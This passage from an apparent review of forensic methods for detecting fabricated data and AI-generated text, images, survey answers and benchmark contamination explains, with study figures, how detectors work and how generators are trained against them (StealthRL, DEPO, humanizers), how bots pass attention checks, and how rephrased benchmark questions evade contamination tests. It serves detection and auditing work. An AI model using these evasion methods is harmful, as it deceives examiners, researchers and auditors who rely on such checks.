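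According to Ohm's law, resistance equals voltage divided by current. Real measurements fit the law only approximately, because each instrument has its own errors. The typical departure was 5.78 × 10⁻³ ohms in the real experiment but 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data. The second figure is about the size of a computer's rounding error, so the script had probably calculated one quantity from the others. The model did no better with the full procedure. Its voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves linearly, while the real circuit operated beyond that range. The data also contained far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

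Perfect agreement with a formula is suspicious only if the researchers claim to have measured every quantity separately, because an honest file with a calculated resistance column, or a patient file with a calculated BMI, would agree just as perfectly. Kimuya and colleagues' results do not establish their claim that language models cannot produce valid data for experiments that differ enough from their training material, however much guidance they receive. They gave the model more information about the experiment but, unlike Taloni, Coco and colleagues, did not tell it which forensic tests it had failed. A forger who learned that the errors were too small could easily enlarge them, but would need more knowledge of the apparatus to get the circuit into the right range and the instrument noise into the right pattern.

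### Results tables in invented papers

*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) describes a detector for papers written entirely by a language model, for use when the examiner has only the tables of results. Its dataset contains 1,012 recent papers on language processing by human authors and 976 papers on similar topics that GPT-4o wrote with invented results. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables could tell the two kinds apart only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.66.

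The detector's main feature compares a table's words with its numbers. A separate language model, called the observer, scores the table twice. One version keeps the title, headings and row labels but masks the numbers, and the other keeps only the digits. Each score is a perplexity, which measures how unexpected a sequence is. If the observer gives the sequence's n symbols probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

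exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n).

The mismatch is the log perplexity of the digits minus that of the words. This subtraction removes much of the effect of topic and table length. Huang and colleagues found that the words in fabricated tables were about as conventional as those in real ones, but the numbers were more unusual relative to the words. The best version of the detector also uses the table's layout and simple properties of its numbers. Fabricated tables had more repeated values, more neatly ordered columns and fewer decimal places.

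On papers by GPT-4o, this version had an AUROC of 0.987. On 197 papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model whose output the detector had not seen in training, the AUROC was 0.883. At a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5%, the loss was much larger:

| Papers written by | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Likelihood ratio | Flagged paper is fabricated, at a base rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.933 | 0.054 | 17 | 26% |
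| GPT-5.2 | 0.883 | 0.218 | 0.054 | 4 | 8% |

One simpler version did even worse. With Qwen as the observer model, it had an AUROC of 0.81 on the GPT-5.2 papers. But it flagged only 3.0% of them, compared with 5.5% of the human papers, so a flag would be slight evidence that a person wrote the paper.

The main evaluation includes no generator tuned to pass TAB-AUDIT, so the drop in detection on GPT-5.2 reflects only the change to a new generator. An adapted generator would presumably evade the detector at least as well. Huang and colleagues have released their code, so a forger could run the detector on each draft. At a true positive rate of 0.218, the detector would miss almost four in five drafts even from an untuned GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues recommend the detector only for deciding which papers to review by hand.

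### AI survey respondents

In an online survey, the generator may supply one row of the dataset at a time. Researchers often include attention checks, questions with an obvious correct answer that a careless participant or a simple program gets wrong. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out that these checks were not designed to catch an opponent that adapts.

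Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that filled in surveys with answers from a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini. Each simulated respondent had a fixed age, education, income and home state, and a record of its earlier answers. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, so the checks had a TPR of about 0.2%. If 2% of human participants fail such a check through carelessness, people fail it ten times as often as this program does.

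Westwood developed the program's instructions using only open-ended questions and questions that test for superhuman ability, then left the instructions unchanged for the main experiments. The standard attention checks were therefore close to held-out tests, but they still failed to detect the program. They measure whether a respondent can read and follow instructions, which a language model does well without being tuned to pass the checks.

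Answers to other questions did show signs that the respondents were simulated. They named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for typical people, though their accuracy did rise with their assigned education, from 30.0% for those who had not finished high school to 95.5% for those with a postgraduate degree. They also never agreed with two statements on a scale measuring a desire for chaos. Westwood chose not to correct this, to avoid tuning the program to the results, but a fraudster could do so with a small change to the instructions.

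Artificial answers may also differ from human ones as a group, even when no single respondent looks wrong. According to *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), answers from language models can vary less than those of human populations. A researcher could test for this in a large sample, though the test would lose power if only a few of the respondents were artificial.

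The study shows what a program can do but doesn't measure how many such programs take part in surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this, funded by the survey company Prolific. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. In a trial run, it had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

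That trial run is consistent with an FPR of up to about 2.4%, so the flags at the 12 companies could all be false positives. It also used five AI systems, none of which is reported to have been adapted to the detector. If adapted programs made up 10% of respondents and the detector caught one in 20 of them, they would add only 0.5 percentage points to the share flagged. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that the researchers tried on the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, infers that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts. That would be consistent with there being few AI respondents, but also with the detector missing the more capable ones. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not let them use the detector.

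Gordon and four colleagues criticise Westwood's study on similar grounds in *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026). The journal that published the original study rejected the reply. They complain that Westwood withheld the program's code, and argue that completing one survey is much easier than surviving on a platform that checks identities and devices and compares a participant's behaviour over many surveys. Such checks are harder to satisfy because the fraudster must maintain a consistent history as well as give plausible answers. But Westwood did not test these checks, and Rothschild and colleagues do not measure how well they work.

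People remain a large source of bad survey data, with or without AI. The psychologist Leib Litman, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who filled in surveys for money. Others take part honestly but get help with their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 sample in which 34.3% of Prolific participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. All of these participants would pass identity and device checks, since each is a real person with a real account.

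## Trained detectors for text and images

Tests on tables and datasets mostly check for specific flaws, such as an impossible mean or surgery on a Sunday. Essays and photographs rarely contain such flaws, so examiners use software that measures more diffuse differences between authentic and machine-made material. The software usually returns a continuous score, which an adversary can use to train a generator.

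### How text detectors work

The most direct approach is to train a classifier on passages labelled as written by people or by language models. OpenAI released an early example alongside GPT-2 in 2019. It uses a network called RoBERTa and was trained on GPT-2's output. A classifier can find differences that nobody has described, but it often does worse on text from models or about subjects that its training examples didn't include.

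Probability-curvature methods need no labelled examples. They use a language model, which gives every possible next word a probability, to check whether the words in a passage are more probable than the alternatives. Machine-written text tends to consist of words that language models rate highly, so most substitutions make it less probable. Human text shows this pattern less strongly. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used method of this kind, calculates

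(log p − m) / s,

where log p is the log probability of the passage, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when the model draws other words for each position. If log p is −310, m is −340 and s is 10, the score is 3, which suggests a machine. With a log p of −338, the score would be 0.2.

A language model may assign a low probability to a passage on an unusual subject even if a machine wrote it. A method called Binoculars corrects for this by using two language models. It measures how improbable the passage is under one model, then divides that by how improbable the second model's predictions are under the first. An unusual subject raises both figures, so it affects the ratio less. A low ratio means that the passage is about as predictable as a language model's own choices, which suggests that a machine wrote it.

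### Using a score as a reward

Goodfellow's method requires access to the discriminator's internals to train the generator, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the detector's scores. Broadly, a language model rewrites a passage several times, the detector scores each version, and training makes the model more likely to produce versions like those that scored as more human. After training on many passages, the model's ordinary style has changed, and it can write without using the detector again.

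A model rewarded only for evading a detector may produce nonsense, because nonsense can also evade the detector. When Tommasel and Rodriguez trained a model without a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, it began repeating the same word or fragment. Researchers therefore usually add such a penalty, a reward for preserving meaning, or both.

Training a model to evade detectors takes modest computing power. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) trained six paraphrasing models, each against a different detector, in about two hours each on eight graphics processors. Large language models would take more computing power to train, but *Humanizing the Machine* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training a small model and using it to shift a larger model's word choices. The AUROC of leading detectors fell by an average of 70.4%. A fall of that size from 0.95 would leave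 0.28, so the detector would usually rate human text as more suspect than machine text. This method requires access to the larger model's word probabilities, and the larger models in the study were open ones that anyone can run.

### Training against two detectors

Ranganath and Ramesh trained their paraphrasing model, StealthRL, against OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier and Fast-DetectGPT. They held out Binoculars and a classifier released with MAGE, a benchmark of human and machine text. They set the thresholds on 15,310 human texts. The trained model rewrote 14,656 machine texts once each, without further access to the detectors. The table gives each detector's TPR at an FPR of 1%, and its AUROC on the StealthRL paraphrases.

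| Detector | Role | TPR, original AI text | TPR, ordinary paraphrase | TPR, StealthRL | AUROC, StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Training | 0.203 | 0.111 | 0.002 | 0.691 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Training | 0.388 | 0.148 | 0.002 | 0.089 |
| Binoculars | Held-out | 0.367 | 0.158 | 0.002 | 0.055 |
| MAGE | Held-out | 0.843 | 0.720 | 0.089 | 0.891 |
| Mean | | 0.450 | 0.284 | 0.024 | 0.432 |

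Three of the four detectors missed more than 60% of AI text even when it was unaltered. The MAGE classifier's flags lost the most value as evidence. If 2% of texts were machine-written, a text it flagged would have a 63% probability of being machine-written before the attack and 15% after it.

The weak detectors also depend on old language models. The RoBERTa classifier was trained on GPT-2 output, Binoculars ran on two sizes of GPT-2, and Fast-DetectGPT ran on GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark in which Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did better, catching 91% to 94% of directly generated text at an FPR of 1%. The mean of 0.024 therefore can't be used to estimate how well current commercial detectors perform.

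After the StealthRL attack, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.055, meaning it rated a StealthRL paraphrase as more suspect than a human text in only 5.5% of comparisons. That is far from the 0.5 expected by chance, although Ranganath and Ramesh describe both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as close to random chance after the attack. Training overshot because the reward kept rising as the detectors' scores fell, even once a text was safely below the threshold. Perplexity under GPT-2, a measure of how unexpected the words are, rose from 27 for the original texts to 149 for the paraphrases. An examiner who anticipated this could flag texts for being too unpredictable. Reversing the Binoculars ranking would give an AUROC of 0.945, at least until forgers adapted to the reversed test.

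The paraphrases were often poor substitutes for the originals. A language model acting as judge rated their quality at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases, and their similarity in meaning at 2.6, compared with 4.1. A common automatic measure, which compares numerical summaries of the two texts, fell only from 0.97 to 0.90, so using it alone would have understated the loss. Ranganath and Ramesh do not report the TPR for only those paraphrases that kept their meaning, so it is unknown how well the detectors catch them.

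Evading detection does not always change the meaning this much. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe DEPO, a method that maximises evasion while keeping average similarity to the original texts at or above a set minimum. They trained it against the MAGE classifier. At an FPR of 1%, the classifier's TPR was 0.92 on original texts, 0.72 on ordinary paraphrases and 0.04 on DEPO's, although both kinds of paraphrase were equally similar to the originals. Removing the similarity requirement lowered the TPR only a little further, to 0.005. Their similarity measure compares words in context, so a paraphrase with one wrong number could still score well. They acknowledge that the measure does not fully capture meaning.

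### When evasion transfers

Tommasel and Rodriguez trained their system, SHADE, against a single surrogate detector modelled on one of the best entries in PAN's 2025 contest. The original language model got one of 66 texts past the surrogate, and the trained model got 65 past it. Part of this success came from letting SHADE write up to ten drafts of each text. When it had only one attempt, 39 of the 66 passed. The trained model also wrote simpler texts, which averaged 374 words instead of 551, used a narrower vocabulary and repeated more word pairs.

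SHADE placed sixth and seventh against the 2026 contest's unseen detectors, which suggests that much of this advantage did not transfer. The seventh-placed version had got only 53 of 66 texts past the surrogate, but its contest score of 0.338 was close to the sixth-placed version's 0.320. Ranks also depend on how well the other teams did, so they do not show the unseen detectors' TPR.

StealthRL probably transferred better than SHADE because its training and held-out detectors responded to some of the same traces. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both measure how predictable a text is to a language model, so a paraphrase that is much less predictable evades both. The MAGE classifier learned from labelled examples and may use other differences, which would explain why it kept more of its power. SHADE trained against one classifier and may have learned to exploit quirks that the contest detectors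 did not share. The two studies also differ in their language models, texts and contest conditions, so comparing them does not prove this explanation.

David and Gervais tested transfer more systematically by running each of their six paraphrasing models against all six detectors. The test texts were AI paraphrases of 300 news summaries. The table shows the percentage of AI texts that four of the detectors missed before and after rewriting by three of the models.

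| Detector tested | Before rewriting | Trained against OpenAI's RoBERTa | Trained against GPTZero | Trained against Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 100 | 96 | 19 | 93 |
| GPTZero | 4 | 2 | 92 | 84 |
| Originality.ai | 0 | 0 | 44 | 94 |
| Sapling | 2 | 2 | 99 | 100 |

Training a generator against OpenAI's classifier did not help it evade the three commercial detectors. The classifier had missed every AI text before training began, so its scores probably contained little information about the traces that better detectors use. Training against Originality.ai's detector, which had caught every AI text, transferred well to the other three. A surrogate (the detector used in training) therefore has to be a good detector itself, but SHADE's surrogate was very accurate on the 2025 contest data and still gave only partial transfer.

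Some of AuthorMist's transfer may come from filtering. For each passage, the system wrote eight versions and kept the one with the lowest average detector score. If that average included the detectors used for evaluation, they were not held out. The percentages also depend on each detector's threshold. Originality.ai's detector missed 94% of the texts from the model trained against it but still had an AUROC of 0.80, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more human texts.

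Evading one detector can make a text easier for another to catch. OpenAI's classifier missed 100% of a paraphrasing model's outputs before that model was trained to evade GPTZero, but only 19% afterward. Wang, Shen and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested StealthRL against RADAR, a classifier trained to withstand paraphrasing. RADAR missed 28% of the original AI texts but only 1% of the StealthRL versions.

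DEPO's results also depended heavily on which detector supplied the reward. On one collection of texts, a version trained against the MAGE classifier got 86% of its paraphrases past that classifier and 65% past RADAR. A version trained against RADAR got 95% past RADAR but only 19% past the MAGE classifier. The two versions were also trained on different texts, so the detector may not explain the whole difference.

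An examiner who adds a second detector should choose one that measures something different from the first, because two detectors that both measure predictability can fail on the same text.

### Commercial detectors and rewritten text

Commercial detectors can be very accurate on text that has not been adapted to evade them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent language models. Both detectors classified all 400 correctly. With only 200 human texts, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The human texts came from a public benchmark, so the companies may have seen them during development.

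Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the same two detectors on rewritten text. They collected 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Gemini 3 Flash write three versions of each. They ran these versions through a commercial humanizer, a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors classify it as human. The table shows the percentage flagged among the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which predate modern chatbots.

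| Version of the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| AI rewrite of the abstract alone | 64 | 38 |
| AI rewrite, with the article supplied | 80 | 45 |
| New AI abstract, written from the article | 97 | 84 |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts, so a flag is still some evidence of AI writing even after the humanizer is used. But at least 96% of the humanized AI versions also pass, so passing is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanizer preserved the abstracts' meaning, so some of the rewrites may have been unusable.

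Detectors are far more likely to flag an author who openly has an AI model improve an abstract than one who also uses a humanizer. Karr and colleagues argue that detector scores should not be used on their own as evidence of misconduct. Their rewriting instructions went beyond correcting grammar to making the prose sound more human, so flag rates for light editing may be lower.

Results for recent original abstracts are harder to interpret because nobody recorded how the authors wrote them. Pangram flagged 15% of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Some of these authors may have used AI, and some of the flags may be false positives.

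Humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detectors. Wang, Zhu and Chen examined the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which ran 11 commercial humanizers on 33 AI-written texts and scored the output with seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the humanizer. Undetectable AI scored lowest, although it defeated both detectors in Karr and colleagues' study. The two tests used different texts and detectors, and perhaps different versions or settings of the humanizer. A buyer or examiner can't assume that a humanizer's result against one detector applies to others.

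Wang, Zhu and Chen also checked whether facts survived the rewriting. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one number, date, name or quoted passage in 35% to 65% of the 20 source texts that contained checkable details. Many of the quoted passages were sample phrases that could be reworded harmlessly, so the range for numbers, dates and names alone was also calculated, at 11% to 58%. They used software to find the changes and AI systems to validate the software, with no human check. Humanizers that evaded detection better tended to keep fewer details, but the relationship was too uncertain to establish a trade-off. An examiner who has a text's sources can use such errors as a further test, though people make them too.

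The same study compared five detectors on 92 passages from US federal agencies. Each passage had a human original, an AI rewrite in deliberately stereotypical AI prose, and further versions from an open humanizer. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, this time running on newer language models, had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.54 on the AI rewrites. On rewrites by 2026 models, both fell below 0.40, although nobody had tuned those rewrites to evade a detector. Predictability may no longer distinguish such text from human writing in the way these methods require.

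Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, was the best of the five. Wang, Zhu and Chen asked it who had produced each text. On the humanized versions, it had an AUROC of 0.86, and a TPR of 0.57 at an FPR of 5%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 11, which would raise a 2% probability of AI writing to 19%. They set this threshold on the same human texts they used for testing, so it may work less well on other texts. At its ordinary threshold, Jev classified 24% of the human originals as AI. Nobody in the study trained a humanizer against Jev, and its TPR could fall if someone trained one with Jev's score as the reward.

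### Traces in images

The pixels in a camera's sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, so every picture from that camera contains the same faint noise pattern. An analyst who has many other photographs from the camera can estimate the pattern and check whether it appears in a disputed one. Suppose the correlation is 0.02. In an image of a million pixels, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.001 if the pixels' noise is independent, so the match is unmistakable. In an altered region of 10,000 pixels, the standard deviation is 0.01, and it is much harder to tell whether the pattern is present. Small manipulations are therefore harder to locate than wholly synthetic images are to recognise.

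Many image generators build a large image by enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave a repeating pattern. Any image can be described as a sum of regular waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail, and the pattern appears as unusual peaks when an analyst measures the strength of each wave. Compressing or resizing an authentic image removes fine detail, which also changes these measurements, so a detector that relies on them needs authentic comparison images that have gone through the same processing.

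Other detectors learn which features to use. Some developers train a network directly on labelled real and synthetic images. Others train a simple classifier on the features that a pretrained, general-purpose image network extracts. Either type of detector may combine frequency patterns with lighting, texture and object shapes.

Many scientific publishers already check images with software. In *Detection or Deception* (December 2024), Gerhard reported that the American Association for Cancer Research had used the tool Proofig since 2021 and that the *Science* journals had announced plans to adopt it. Proofig's founder said a new version could detect AI-generated images, but the article gives no error rates. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, who worked on the total variation bound for text, told Gerhard that detectors work better on images than on text but that a determined adversary can evade both fairly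 easily.

### Images adapted to a detector

Small changes to the pixels of a finished image can defeat detectors of synthetic images, as they do other image classifiers. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) showed this for a leading classifier of the time. According to a 2024 survey, *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection*, several kinds of small change made the classifier perform worse than chance while keeping visible distortion low. Later researchers extended such attacks to other detectors but, according to the survey, not to the more modern ones. The 2020 result therefore can't be used to estimate how a detector built in 2026 would perform under these attacks.

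*RAID* (2025) is a benchmark dataset for testing how well detectors of AI-generated images withstand adversarial changes. Detectors can be compared directly because they are all tested on the same images. But since those images are fixed, the benchmark measures whether evasion transfers to a new detector, not how well that detector handles images adapted to it. It also covers changes to finished images, and a generator trained to evade a detector could produce a different kind of fake. Published measurements of recent image generators trained this way, at a fixed low false positive rate, appear scarce.

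### What experts notice

Two recent studies tested whether specialists can recognise synthetic scientific images by eye. The first, summarised in RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), involved 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries. Half of its 264 X-ray images were authentic, and the rest came from ChatGPT or from RoentGen, an open model that generates chest X-rays.

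The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% identified AI-generated images. Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they distinguished real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%. Individual accuracy on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%. Radiologists with more experience were no more accurate, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than the others.

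The 41% figure is more relevant to hospitals and journals, where readers usually have no reason to expect a fake. Even 75% accuracy would provide little protection. If the radiologists were equally accurate on real and synthetic images, they would be three times as likely to flag a synthetic image as a real one. If 2% of images were synthetic, a flagged image would then have about a 6% probability of being synthetic.

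*Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (Reeves-McLaren, 2026) reports on a blind survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscopy images from AI-generated ones. Their accuracy was between 40% and 51%, no better than guessing. The fakes had taken less than an hour to make with commercially available tools.

Reeves-McLaren concludes that fabricated measurements of materials have become almost impossible to detect with current methods. The survey supports this only for people judging images by eye. Software can measure weak patterns across a million pixels that no microscopist could see. On results tables, Huang and colleagues' best detector did far better than three doctoral students. In the radiograph study, four general-purpose AI models were 57% to 85% accurate on the ChatGPT images, but these results don't show what a detector trained for the task could do.

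The images in these two studies were also unadapted. Their makers wanted them to look realistic, but nobody is reported to have tuned them against detection software. An image that fools every radiologist may still contain a frequency trace that software can easily detect, and removing that trace may make the image look wrong to a radiologist. Human accuracy on unadapted images therefore doesn't show how well software would detect adapted ones.

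The radiograph researchers have published a set of their images, which an evaluator could use to measure a detector's true positive rate before adapting a generator to evade it. They also described the signs that revealed the fakes, such as overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and unusually clean fractures. Radiologists can learn to look for these signs, but a forger can also read the description and discard the images that show them.

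## Tests on AI training data

Developers train AI models on more data than anyone could read, and usually publish little of it. An auditor may want to know whether a developer trained a model on the answers to a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models. The auditor may also ask how much of the training data is machine-made, whether someone planted harmful examples in it, and whether the data the developer shows are the data it used. A developer who wants a higher score has a reason to hide benchmark answers in the training data, and a data supplier may want to hide machine-made text or planted examples.

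The available tests depend on the auditor's access. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, distinguish four levels:

| Access | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's answers, and how much they vary when it answers the same question repeatedly |
| Output probabilities | How predictable the model finds the wording of a question or answer |
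| Weights | The model's learned parameters and internal activity |
| Training data | Copies or paraphrases of benchmark questions, machine-made text and planted examples |

Anyone can reach the second and third levels for a model with published weights, but usually only the developer has the training data.

### Benchmark answers

Many benchmarks are on the public web, so a developer can collect their questions by accident. Dekoninck and colleagues sort developers into four types. A proactive developer removes benchmark questions from the training data, and an honest-but-negligent one takes no effective steps to remove them. An openly malicious developer trains on them deliberately, and an evasively malicious one also tries to hide it. Dekoninck and colleagues thought most developers were probably honest but negligent, since few papers on new models described removing benchmark questions.

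One experiment gave Phi-2, a small language model, further training on general instructions mixed with half of the questions from four benchmarks, to test whether an evasive developer would get caught. One copy of the model was trained on the original questions and answers, and another on versions rephrased by GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each copy answered correctly after training on them five times. The last row gives the true positive rate (TPR) of a test that flags questions that are unusually predictable to the model, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

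| | No benchmark questions | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.3 | 60.3 | 46.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.6 | 91.4 | 60.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.7 | 91.7 | 55.9 |
| ARC (school science) | 58.6 | 99.5 | 70.4 |
| Average | 43.1 | 85.7 | 58.1 |
| TPR of the predictability test | | 21.2 | 1.2 |

Rephrasing the benchmark questions kept about a third of the gain, 15 percentage points on average, but reduced a flag's likelihood ratio from 21 to 1.2, so a flag provided almost no evidence. None of the other tests on individual questions had a true positive rate above 1.6% on the rephrased version. These tests detect memorised wording, and a model can learn the answer to a question without memorising the benchmark's wording.

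The evasive model's scores also rose by 6 points on the half of the benchmarks it had never seen. A developer who finds contamination and reports the score on the remaining questions may therefore still overstate the model's ability. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested the models on newly rephrased questions, hoping this would remove a contaminated model's advantage. The openly contaminated model's lead over the clean one shrank from 44 to 33 points, but the evasive model kept its 15-point lead.

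An auditor with the training data can do much better. A language model that compared training examples with benchmark questions recognised over 97% of the ordinary rephrasings. When Dekoninck and colleagues rephrased the questions more heavily, it recognised between 12% and 50%, depending on the benchmark. A developer can run the same comparison and drop whatever it flags, so the auditor would find nothing. Training on the remaining questions raised scores by 8 points, about half as much as before, so evading the test reduced the benefit of cheating.

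### How much a clean result is worth

One question gives little evidence, but an auditor can combine a test's scores over a whole benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many questions this takes. Suppose the developer used a fraction α of the questions, and these score e standard deviations higher on average than unused ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the contamination at an FPR of 5%, the auditor needs about

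(2.49 / (α × e))²

questions. If e is 0.5 and the developer used every question, 25 are enough. If the developer used one in ten, the auditor needs about 2,500. AIME, a mathematics contest popular as a benchmark, has 30 problems a year. Even if a developer used all 30, the test would need an e of at least 0.45. A finding of no contamination therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the smallest contaminated share that the test could have detected.

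Adaptation works by lowering e, and halving e quadruples the number of questions needed. In a controlled experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on benchmark items in several forms. Items scored 1.01 standard deviations higher than unseen ones when the model had trained on the original text, 0.70 higher when it had trained on paraphrases, and no higher when it had trained only on the answers. These paraphrases were easier to detect than those in the Phi-2 experiment, possibly because Phi-2 was trained only to predict answers and so memorised less of the questions.

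The formula is also too optimistic for small samples. In nine configurations that met the study's validity checks, tests using the number of questions it recommended detected contamination between 1% and 74% of the time, instead of the intended 80%. Shihab and colleagues got better results by simulating the actual test. But both methods need two comparable sets of questions, one that the model is known to have seen and one that it is known not to have seen, and outsiders rarely have these for a closed model. Shihab and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits reached the right conclusion.

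### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long solution before giving its answer. Developers often train such models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself and is rewarded for reaching the right answer.

Reinforcement learning can make contamination from earlier fine-tuning harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on other problems. The AUROC of the best of ten tests, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, fell from 0.89 to 0.80 after the reinforcement learning. The AUROC of a simpler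 test based on predictability alone fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

Wang, Li and colleagues traced most of this loss to clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model. Without clipping, the simpler test's AUROC fell only to 0.73. Many developers use clipping to keep training stable, so they may hide contamination without intending to. The contaminated model's advantage over one with clean fine-tuning also shrank, from 8.8 points before reinforcement learning to 5.0 points after both models had received it on clean problems.

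In another experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues took four finished reasoning models and trained them, as a last step, on half the questions in each benchmark. Average scores rose by between 3 and 12 points, but the test that had previously performed best had an average AUROC of only 0.60. The models had become more confident about equally on the seen and unseen halves, so a test that compares the two could not reliably detect the training.

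Contamination can also happen during reinforcement learning, which doesn't train the model to reproduce a given text, so tests for memorised wording have little to detect. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), such tests scored between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing, after reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems left a far stronger trace.

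Newer tests look for habits in a model's reasoning instead of memorised words. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Critique, which has a model solve a problem and then asks it for a different solution. The test measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. It flags the problem as likely training data if the pattern of uncertainty is similar in both solutions, because a model that has practised a problem tends to repeat the same reasoning. The average AUROC was 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another.

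*Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires only the model's outputs. It collects 32 solutions to each problem and measures how many edits it would take to turn one into another. Solutions to problems used in training are more alike than solutions to new problems. The test's average AUROC over eight models was 0.70. Other developers had released four of these models. For those four, the training problems came from training sets and the new ones mostly from contests, so the test may partly have detected a difference between the sources. On the other four, which Zhang and colleagues trained under controlled conditions, the average was still 0.68.

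Self-Critique performed worse when another group tested it. Tao and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.66 across two models on two kinds of logic puzzle. Zhang and colleagues followed the same set-up with the same two starting models and got 0.50. The difference may come from how each group trained its models, but an auditor seldom knows how a suspect model was trained.

An AUROC of 0.70 is weak evidence about any single problem. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, it corresponds to a TPR of about 0.18 at an FPR of 0.05, or a likelihood ratio below 4. Combining scores across a benchmark gives stronger evidence. About 45 problems would be enough to detect that a developer had used half of them in training, according to Shihab and colleagues' formula, but a single year of AIME has only 30. *LaRA* (2026) instead looks for signs of problems used in training in a model's internal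 layers, which requires access to the weights.

The main experiments on Self-Critique and on Zhang and colleagues' test did not include a model trained to pass these tests, so it is unknown how well either would detect one. But contamination during reinforcement learning may be less useful to developers. When Wang, Li and colleagues added benchmark questions to a short period of reinforcement learning, scores were not clearly higher than with clean problems.

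### The share of machine-made data

AI-generated text can harm a model that learns from it. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical records, then trained each new generation only on records written by the previous one. After four generations, the vocabulary of the radiology reports had fallen from 12,078 words to about 200, and findings such as masses and fractures had vanished from the sample. Real medical records would decline more slowly, because people still write many of them. In the study, mixing in real data and filtering for quality together preserved diversity.

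How well a small vocabulary identifies machine-made records depends on the model and the kind of record. When a larger model learned from eye clinic notes in the same way, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, mostly through irrelevant words, while specialist terms became rarer. A test that flags small vocabularies would have rated the model's notes as more authentic than the originals.

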